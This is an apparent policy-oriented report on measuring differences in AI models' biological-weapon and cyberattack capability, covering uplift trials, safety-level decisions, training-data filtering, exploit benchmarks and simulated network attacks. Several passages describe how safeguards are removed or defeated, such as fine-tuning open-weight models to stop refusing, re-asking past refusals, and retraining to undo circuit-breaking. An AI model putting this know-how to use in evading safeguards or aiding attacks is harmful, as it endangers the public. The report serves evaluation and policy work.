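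### Why exams and laboratory work disagree

The two 2026 studies used many of the same models, so a difference in models is unlikely to explain why one found a large effect and the other did not. The tasks differed much more. An expert who writes a test question has already noticed the problem, described it in the right technical terms and left out everything irrelevant. A novice in a laboratory has to do all of this before a model can help, and must then recognise a bad answer.

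Hong and colleagues found that models frequently recommended the wrong sequences and materials in the molecular cloning task. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but their requests were correct about as often.

Some laboratory skills are also hard to learn from text. Judging whether cells look healthy, or handling them without contaminating them, is easier after watching someone do it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Models can examine photographs, but 40 percent of the people with access to models never uploaded one. People who used the models heavily did no better at cell culture than those who used them lightly.

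A single mistake can also ruin a multi-step laboratory project, whereas on an exam it only lowers the score. Someone who gets nine out of ten essential steps right may produce nothing, though the same record on an exam would earn 90 percent. Completion of the whole project is therefore a realistic measure, but it has little statistical power when almost everyone fails.

Models could help an attacker more than the laboratory result suggests. A determined attacker might work for longer than eight weeks and learn to use the models better, and developers have since released stronger ones. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that people overestimate how much of a barrier the need for hands-on, unwritten knowledge is. One of its examples is a Norwegian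 ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. On the other hand, the trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

The trial also could not rank the models, because participants switched freely among them. Ranking them would require a separate group for each model. If about 6.6 percent of people succeed with one model, detecting a doubled success rate with another would take roughly 300 people per group under the usual statistical standards. Repeating such a trial for every new release would be expensive, which is one reason developers still rely on written tests and short planning exercises.

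### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

The best-documented comparison between two models comes from such a planning exercise. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day in May 2025 but assigned them different AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which determine the protections each model needs. The threshold for ASL-3 is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic decided that Sonnet 4 was below this threshold and needed only ASL-2 protections. It could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so it released that model under ASL-3 as a precaution.

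In Anthropic's uplift trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used the internet, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25 percent (± 13) for the control group, 42 percent (± 11) for people with Sonnet 4, and 63 percent (± 13) for people with Opus 4. Anthropic put the uplift at 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Sonnet 3.7, from the previous round of testing, had an uplift of 1.53 times under the updated grading scheme. Every plan still contained critical failures.

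Anthropic treated an uplift of up to 2.8 times as acceptable and an uplift of 5 times or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3. Ho and Berg found these limits confusing because a fivefold uplift from a control score of 25 percent would require a score of 125 percent, and Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores.

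Whether the 21-point gap between the two models was statistically clear depends on what the ± figures mean. Anthropic did not define them in its account of the trial or report a significance test for the gap. A rough calculation gives a different answer for each of the usual meanings:

- If they are 95 percent confidence intervals, the true gap is probably between 4 and 38 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation.
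- If they are standard deviations, which describe the spread among individuals, the range is about 10 to 32 points with nine people per group, and the gap is clear.
- If they are standard errors, which describe the uncertainty of each average, the range is about −12 to 54 points, and chance could explain the gap.

Opus 4 therefore did better in the published results, but they do not establish a clear difference between the models. Anthropic had tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which it thought was probably less capable than the released one, so the gap between the two released models may have been smaller.

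Anthropic did not base its decision on this trial alone. Its other tests show where the two models differed:

| Test | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 (best of five attempts) | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 (success within five attempts) | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Weapons knowledge questions answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Creative biology questions | 0.45 ± 0.08 | 0.37 ± 0.08 |

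The widest gap was on the first long task, which required a model to complete many connected steps. Anthropic could rule out ASL-3 if a model scored below 0.50 on the long tasks, and it counted a score above 0.80 as positive evidence of ASL-3 ability. Opus 4 scored above 0.80 on the first task, while Sonnet 4 scored between 0.50 and 0.80 on both. On the 33 knowledge questions, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had identical scores, slightly below those of older Claude models, so a legislature that used only a short quiz could easily have treated the two as equals.

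Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned both models over three days. They thought that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, and that Sonnet 4's improvements were too small to increase harm. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Together, these results are considerably better evidence of a difference between the models than the uplift trial alone. Willingness to answer cannot explain the difference, because the trial used models without safeguards and the specialists tested such versions too.

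### Ratings from other companies and later tests

OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. O'Brien and colleagues quote the company's decision to treat the launch as "high capability in the Biological and Chemical domain". Google DeepMind had warned that within a few months a revision of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model might reach the company's critical level for helping novices.

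These ratings show that the companies considered some of their models more hazardous than others, but different companies' ratings aren't on a common scale. A "High" rating at OpenAI and an ASL-3 rating at Anthropic came from different tests and different judgements about how cautious to be. Ho and Berg considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but nobody had published results for o4-mini in Anthropic's planning trial.

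Some companies had published very little to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credits only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial. Ho and Berg mention an earlier trial for Meta's Llama 3, but found no published information on biological evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. A model may lack a worrying rating because its developer has not tested it or has not published the results.

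Outside testers can fill part of this gap, as the November 2026 comparison of Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro shows. Government institutes and independent researchers have also compared models from several developers. The UK's AI Security Institute evaluated five models in May 2024, and RAND has examined more than 30 across several analyses. However, some of this work did not name the models, so it can show a lawmaker that models differ but not which ones are more capable.

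Tests now also address harder questions. A later Anthropic system card, the report that accompanies a model's release, covers a virology uplift trial for ASL-4, the level at which a model could substantially help state programmes, and adversarial testing with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, RAND, 2026) found that AI agents could manage the first interactions with specialised biological software. It concluded that this could lower the expertise an attacker needs, and recommended specific tests of what agents can design. Two models with the same exam score may differ greatly in how well they operate such software.

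The human trials are already dated because they used models from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) lists a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as the cheaper companion to Opus 5.5. The trials are still evidence that models can differ, but they cannot show how much the newest models would help an attacker.

### Models of equal size with different knowledge

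Bigger models usually know more biology. O'Brien and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether hazardous capability depends on size alone. They trained several models from scratch with the same design, number of parameters (6.9 billion) and amount of text (about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words). The main difference was that they removed most documents related to biological threats from some models' training data.

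The filter worked in two stages. A program first selected documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. A small language model, trained on examples experts had labelled, then classified each of those documents by whether it was about a dangerous topic. The whole process took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the first stage had selected, 8 to 10 percent of the total.

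The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions in WMDP. Because a model can guess many of the answers, they removed questions that other models had answered correctly from the choices alone. They also used a format that never shows the model the answers side by side, and in that format the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored somewhat above chance but below the unfiltered model. Their scores on general knowledge and common-sense reasoning did not noticeably fall.

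O'Brien and colleagues also tried to undo this difference by training the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models still had less of the hazardous knowledge than the unfiltered model. By comparison, other safeguards usually fail after a few hundred steps of further training.

The models were nearly equal in size, training and general test scores, but differed in their knowledge of biological threats. This shows that general ability does not always come with hazardous knowledge. No threshold based on parameters or training compute could have distinguished these models.

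The experiment does not show that a developer could make a leading model safe in biology by filtering its training data. The model tested was small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers did not try to match the best models of that size. Large models may be able to work out missing facts from the general biology left in the data. WMDP also tests factual knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker would need.

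A filtered model can also use information that someone supplies later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions with the help of another model and tested the filtered models with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. A user could supply similar information by pasting in a scientific paper or connecting the model to a search engine.

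Developers can add a second safeguard called circuit-breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing becomes scrambled when it encounters a dangerous topic. Filtered models with this safeguard resisted answering even when given the passage. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

To find out what a filtered model can do, testers therefore need to try it with documents and search tools, as SB 1047's early definition would have allowed. O'Brien and colleagues note that even then the model may give an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could use the search tool directly.

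One of Zhang and colleagues' results fits this argument. In a virology design task, all the novices received the key scientific paper at the start. Those without models scored 58 percent and those with models scored 53 percent, a difference that was not significant. This was the only one of the study's eight benchmarks on which access to models did not improve the novices' scores, though missing instructions and some refusals by the models make the result less reliable than the others.

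## Differences between models in cyberattack ability

Researchers can safely let a model carry out a cyberattack on their own computers, which they cannot do with a biological attack. A program then checks whether the attack crashed the target or extracted a secret, so testers can repeat the attack hundreds of times. The evidence on cyberattacks is therefore more direct and more plentiful than the evidence on biology. The gap in ability between models is small at some steps of an attack and very large at others.

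### The steps of an attack

An attack usually starts with a vulnerability, a mistake in software that lets someone do what its makers did not intend. Finding one can mean searching through millions of lines of code without knowing whether they contain any. The attacker then needs an exploit, code that uses the vulnerability to gain something, such as control of the machine. Triggering a vulnerability is much easier than exploiting it, because a bad input may only crash the program. Even a working exploit typically gives the attacker only one computer. To take over a company's network, the attacker has to move from that computer to others, collecting passwords and permissions on the way.

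ExploitBench, a test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Bugcrowd, measures how well a model can exploit known software flaws, not whether it can find them. It uses 41 flaws, all since repaired, in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives the flawed software and the repair, and a program checks how far its exploit gets. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026.

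All the models could trigger the flaws, so they would have looked about equal if the test had stopped there. Only models from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress inside V8's sandbox, the walled-off memory that should contain an attack, and only Mythos could reliably get out of it. Mythos gained full control of V8 through 21 of the 41 flaws, with up to 300 turns per attempt and six attempts per flaw. No other model did this with the same tools, though one did it for two flaws with a private set of tools.

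Building exploits and chaining them together are closer than spotting flaws to the "precise instructions" that SB 1047's final text required.

### Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to look for unknown software flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave Mythos a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. Mythos first rated each of the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a vulnerability. Separate copies of the model then read different files, tested possible vulnerabilities on the running program and wrote reports, which another copy checked. For OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, a thousand such runs cost under $20,000 in total. One run found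 a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and would let an attacker crash machines remotely.

Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos for exploits and had a complete, working one by the next morning. This evidence is anecdotal, unlike the controlled trials in biology, but it suggests that users need little skill of their own.

The company's comparisons with older models show the difference more clearly. In one test, each model had 250 attempts to write exploits for the Firefox browser, five for each of 50 known crashes. Mythos succeeded fully 181 times and Opus 4.6 twice. *Firefox 147*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's system card, gives these results as 72.4 and 0.8 percent and adds that the test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences.

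The score of 181 makes Mythos look more versatile than it was, because almost every successful run used the same two flaws. According to *Section 3* of the notes, Mythos's rate of full success fell from 72.4 to 4.4 percent when Anthropic removed those flaws. Mythos still achieved at least partial control in 85.2 percent of attempts, compared with 7.6 percent for Opus 4.6. The gap between the models therefore remained wide, but most of it was now in partial successes.

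ExploitGym, a university-led benchmark, is less prone to this problem because it has 898 flaws from many different programs. Cheng and colleagues gave each model two hours per flaw, with some standard defences switched off. Mythos exploited 157 of the flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Neither model could have exploited all 898, since ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70 percent of them allow a full exploit.

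Another of Anthropic's tests combined finding flaws with exploiting them. Anthropic ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at grades 1 and 2, and Mythos caused 595, a little over twice as many. The gap was much larger at grade 5, where Mythos had ten successes and the older models had none.

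Anthropic decided not to release Mythos generally. It gave access to a limited group of companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing important software before models of similar ability became widely available. Cheng and colleagues write that the company was most worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

Outsiders could not check most of this at first. Over 99 percent of the flaws Mythos found were still unpatched in April, so Anthropic withheld the details. The company also had a commercial interest in its model's reputation, and some security experts dismissed the announcement as marketing.

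### Attacks on simulated networks

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Mythos solved 73 percent of expert-level "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve any puzzle at that level before April 2025.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

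Three successes against none is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the two models were equally good, all three successes would still go to Mythos about one time in ten. The average number of steps is more informative because it also includes the failed attempts. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and published the results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer Mythos also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had finished before.

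By then these ranges had become too easy for the best models. Neither range had defenders or security tools, and AISI had planted the weaknesses. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results for a harder network with stronger security and no planted route. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

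| Simulated network | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
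| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Zero Energy result, reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), shows the clearest difference between models in the evidence. The models started with a network connection but no passwords, and their only instruction was to obtain the stored credentials of an administrator in the research department. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while one by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

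AISI listed many reasons not to assume that the models would do as well against a real company. It had disabled the models' safeguards. The network was small, had automated protection but no security staff, and lacked one of the standard Windows defences. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These weaknesses matter less for comparing models, because GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same network and made no progress. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, published a post the same week titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

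Differences in cyberattack ability between older and newer models build up quickly. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. With the same budget, the newer Mythos solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. In February 2026, before it had tested Mythos, AISI estimated that the length of task leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows almost sixfold in a year.

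### Chinese open-weight models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models from several developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and that developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, AISI found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI tested both on 70 short tasks, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and on The Last Ones.

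GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks at all four levels of difficulty, but on the simulated network it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the network. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. Those results may also reflect a general difficulty with long projects more than a lack of hacking knowledge, though that difficulty would also limit an attacker who wants a model to work alone.

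At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight models. An attacker could afford about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, but the extra attempts help only if the model sometimes gets past the hard step. Safeguards hardly affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, and AISI got around the refusals by asking again.

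### Small models and the flaws credited to Mythos

The best-known argument that models differ less than Anthropic claimed came from AISLE, a security company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos and showed it to eight other models, most of them small or cheap and many of them open-weight. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight spotted a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

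The FreeBSD flaw is fairly simple. The program copies up to 400 bytes from a network message into a space with room for 96, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw is subtler. A missing check lets an attacker send a number so far out of range that the program's arithmetic wraps around, and the program then treats the number as both too low and too high. As a result, it deletes the last entry in a list and then tries to add to the deleted entry. Only one of the eight models identified this whole sequence. Another rated the FreeBSD flaw correctly but rated the OpenBSD code as robust.

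Fort concluded that cybersecurity ability is "jagged", meaning that no model is best at every task. He also concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model itself. He added that he had not shown that small models could find and exploit these flaws on their own, but people who cited the results often left that out.

Fort helped the models a great deal by giving them the one function that contained the flaw, sometimes with a hint. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester, points out that the OpenBSD prompt told the models to consider what happens when the numbers wrap around, which is most of the answer.

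At a reader's suggestion, Fort ran a follow-up test in which he showed the models the FreeBSD function again with the flaw repaired. Of the six models he tested three times, only one called the repaired code safe every time. Three, including the smallest, reported a flaw every time. A program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would also have found the original flaw in every test, so those three models' perfect scores on the original code are poor evidence of understanding.

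False alarms matter far more in a real search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one serious flaw. A model that always catches the flaw but also flags 5 percent of sound functions produces about 500 false reports along with the true one, and somebody has to check them all. Fort answers that a well-designed system does this checking, and that many cheap models searching everywhere can beat one brilliant model that looks in the wrong place. This is plausible, but it is a claim about AISLE's system, not about a small model that an attacker downloads.

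Two other security vendors tested the inference more directly. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, received the whole file containing each flaw, with eight attempts per model. None gave a fully correct account of either flaw. GPT-5.4 came closest on the FreeBSD flaw, naming the right function and part of the mechanism in two attempts. The models did much better when they saw only the relevant function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD flaw in all eight attempts, and Opus 4.6 fully explained the OpenBSD flaw once.

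Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reported better results with the same two leading models. The model first split the file into chunks (42 for FreeBSD), and a separate copy then examined each chunk and could consult the rest of the code. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Both models had only partial success on two other flaws from Anthropic's announcement.

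Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts but found it in all three of Vidoc's runs. Both companies told the model which file to search, so the difference is probably due to how Vidoc divided the work. This supports Fort's view that the surrounding system matters, but it also limits what Semgrep's failures prove. A model that finds a flaw once in a hundred tries has a 92 percent chance of missing it in eight straight attempts, and Anthropic had used a thousand runs on OpenBSD.

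Neither company tested the full task Mythos had performed, which was to search a whole operating system without knowing that a particular file contained a flaw. Vidoc's results also do not count the false alarms from the other chunks. The tests support the claim that good public models, in a good system, could already find many of these flaws, but there is very little support for the stronger claim that small models can do what Mythos did.

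### Finding flaws and exploiting them

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, separates finding flaws from exploiting them. It combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI could not tell how large the improvement in finding flaws was.

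The number of flaws found depends on how hard people search as well as on a model's ability. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations in May 2026 were 262 percent above the 2025 average, and according to the penetration tester's essay, Mythos found 271 of the 423 security flaws fixed in Firefox in April. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, so people were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

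The results for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggest that they might. Other AI tools had already searched it thoroughly, and Mythos found just one minor vulnerability. Fort says in the comments on the essay that AISLE's system then found six more. In FreeBSD, AISLE found three flaws after Anthropic had finished its scan. AISLE uses models from several companies, including Anthropic, so these results show how much a specialised system adds, but not how the models inside it compare.

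Mythos can even rank near the bottom at finding a particular kind of flaw. In August 2026, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested how well models find flaws that let web application users open other people's records by changing an identifier. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 in the share of known flaws found, and an open-weight model that cost $4.29 a run did better. Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method from the others and had it look for many kinds of flaw at once, so its exact rank is unreliable. The result is still a good reason not to infer every cyber skill from one score.

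The difference between models in exploiting flaws also has exceptions. *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a critical blog post by flyingpenguin, reports that outside researchers started from a published description of the FreeBSD flaw and used Opus 4.6 to build two working exploits in about four hours, a week before Anthropic announced Mythos. An older model can evidently exploit an easy flaw once somebody has found it, even though it fails at nearly all the harder ones in ExploitGym.

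### Attack and defence draw on the same ability

In cybersecurity, dual use means that a report explaining a flaw is useful both to the people who maintain the software and to anyone who wants to attack it. Carlini and colleagues say that general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently made Mythos better at both attacking software and repairing flaws, and that Anthropic did not train it specifically to attack.

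AISI used leading models to test its own research platform for two weeks and found several real security problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. An intruder with the same models and access could have found that problem too.

Security patches can also help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new reveals the flaw. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos worked from public patches to Firefox and Windows. It crashed Windows using 18 of 21 flaws and built eight exploits, the slowest of which took about 5.7 hours. Many organisations take far longer to install an update. In the Firefox part of the test, Anthropic gave each model 50 attempts at each of 18 flaws. Mythos triggered seven of the flaws on every attempt, while Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.8 did so for only one.

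Models differ most in their ability to build exploits, which also appears to be the most purely offensive step. Fort argues that defenders need to build exploits much less often than they need to find, sort and repair flaws. But a working exploit also proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos raised few false alarms, which saves maintainers a great deal of time. A legal threshold based on building exploits would therefore separate models more clearly than one based on spotting flaws, but it would still cover the models that defenders most want.

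Test scores cannot separate offensive from defensive uses. Only one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, is explicitly about defence, but a high score on the others also suggests that a model could help a security team. A law can deal with this through the duties it attaches to a covered model, such as controls on who gets access. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic released one model in two forms in June 2026. Fable 5 passed cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, and Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards. The article's title is misleading because Anthropic had blocked the underlying model's cyber capabilities, not removed them. Under the definition in SB 1047's early text, both forms had the same hazardous capability. The US government restricted both later that month.

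Attackers and defenders do not benefit equally from equal ability. Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre warned in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (summarised in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A hospital must make sure that a repair will not stop its equipment from working, whereas a criminal whose exploit fails can try another hospital.

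## How the choice of test decides the answer

Models vary in hazardous capability, but a law requires a yes-or-no answer for each one. Testers reach that answer through a capability evaluation. They decide which attack to test for (the threat model), pick a safe task to stand in for it, choose a version of the AI model, try to bring out its full ability, score the results, and apply a rule that turns the scores into a finding. Careful testers can disagree at every step, and a single disagreement can sometimes change whether the law covers the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, documents these choices for one model.

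### From a threat to a task

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 against two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make a known chemical or biological weapon. It crosses CB-2 only if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having crossed CB-1 but decided that it had not crossed CB-2. If a statute simply covered models that "help with biological weapons", whether it covered Mythos 5.1 would depend on which attacker the testers had in mind.

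Small changes in wording matter too. In May 2026 Anthropic revised CB-2, its threshold for new weapons. The blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the old wording covered models that could "significantly help threat actors", while the new wording covers only those that can replace scarce expertise, which is strictly harder to do. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, which under the old wording would have been close to a finding that the model had crossed the threshold.

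Since nobody can test either threat directly, Anthropic used indirect tests. Its automated tests for CB-1 were two long planning tasks about obtaining a virus, the VCT virology test, and a task to design DNA fragments that would get past DNA-synthesis companies' screening.

| Stand-in task | Result Anthropic would consider notable | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | above 0.80 | 0.81 |
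| Long virology task 2 | above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| VCT | 0.221 (experts' average) or above | 0.58 |
| DNA screening | all criteria met for 10 of 10 viruses | 1 of 10 |

A law would cover this model if it relied on any of the first three tests, but not if it relied on the DNA test. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA test because its automatic grading may reject workable designs and accept unworkable ones. That is a good reason, but the developer would also be dropping the only one of the four tests on which its model fell short.

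Mythos 5.1 exceeded the threshold on the first long task by only 0.01. Anthropic had recently updated its version of VCT so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. The update moved Claude Opus 5 from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not think these changes reflected real differences in ability. But a drop as large as Opus 5's would have taken Mythos 5.1 from 0.81 to 0.77 on the long task, which is below the threshold.

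### Which version counts as the model

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different filters. Fable 5.1, the public version, blocks risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1, which is available to vetted users, has looser filters. In the previous pair, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks such as building exploits. Fable 5, which passed such tasks to Opus 4.8, performed about as well as that model. A regulator who tested the public product would therefore have measured the older model's ability on those tasks.

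Testing the model without safeguards is the better way to decide which developers have duties. A company can change its filters within hours, and a model should not move in and out of a law's scope each time it does. Anyone who steals the weights also gets the model without the filters. Testing the product, which shows what most people can get from it, is better for checking whether developers have met their duties.

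Removing the safeguards can itself affect the scores, though. Several of Mythos 5.1's biology scores come from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which Anthropic trained without the usual refusals. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks. People who worked with it also found that it gave overoptimistic plans and guessed at figures, and Anthropic thought these faults might be worse in this version than in the final one. The scores may therefore understate what the final weights can do, although Anthropic considered the snapshot representative.

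Testers of an open-weight model also have to consider what other people could turn it into. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, before it released its gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company acted as a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing time and could train an existing model further, but could not build one from scratch. OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests, then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. It did not release these versions.

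On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. Human experts scored about 20 percent, and a version of the model with further training scored higher than the experts. A legal threshold set at the experts' score would exclude the released model but cover the version with further training, which a determined user could carry out.

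Further training did not always make such a difference. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, the model still scored below the experts even after OpenAI trained it on that skill. Its cybersecurity scores hardly changed, since the original model had never refused those tasks and access to a web browser rarely helped. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the remaining failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon.

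Wallace and colleagues did not give other companies' open-weight models the same further training, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what those models could do in the worst case. A statute that relied on such uneven testing could cover one company's model and leave out an equally capable one. The law would also have to limit how much further training counts, as SB 1047 did with its 25 percent cut-off.

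### How hard the testers try

Once testers have chosen a version, they decide how much time, money and help it gets. Many published tests stop a model after a fixed number of tokens, so a low score may only mean that it ran out. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured this at AISI by giving leading models much larger budgets than usual. The average gains from the larger budgets depended heavily on the test:

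| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
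| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Cybersecurity was among the areas where more tokens helped. On 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models that AISI tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores were lower bounds on what they could do.

Even a score that has stopped rising can be hard to interpret. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both levelled off before the limit. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the end of its ability, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

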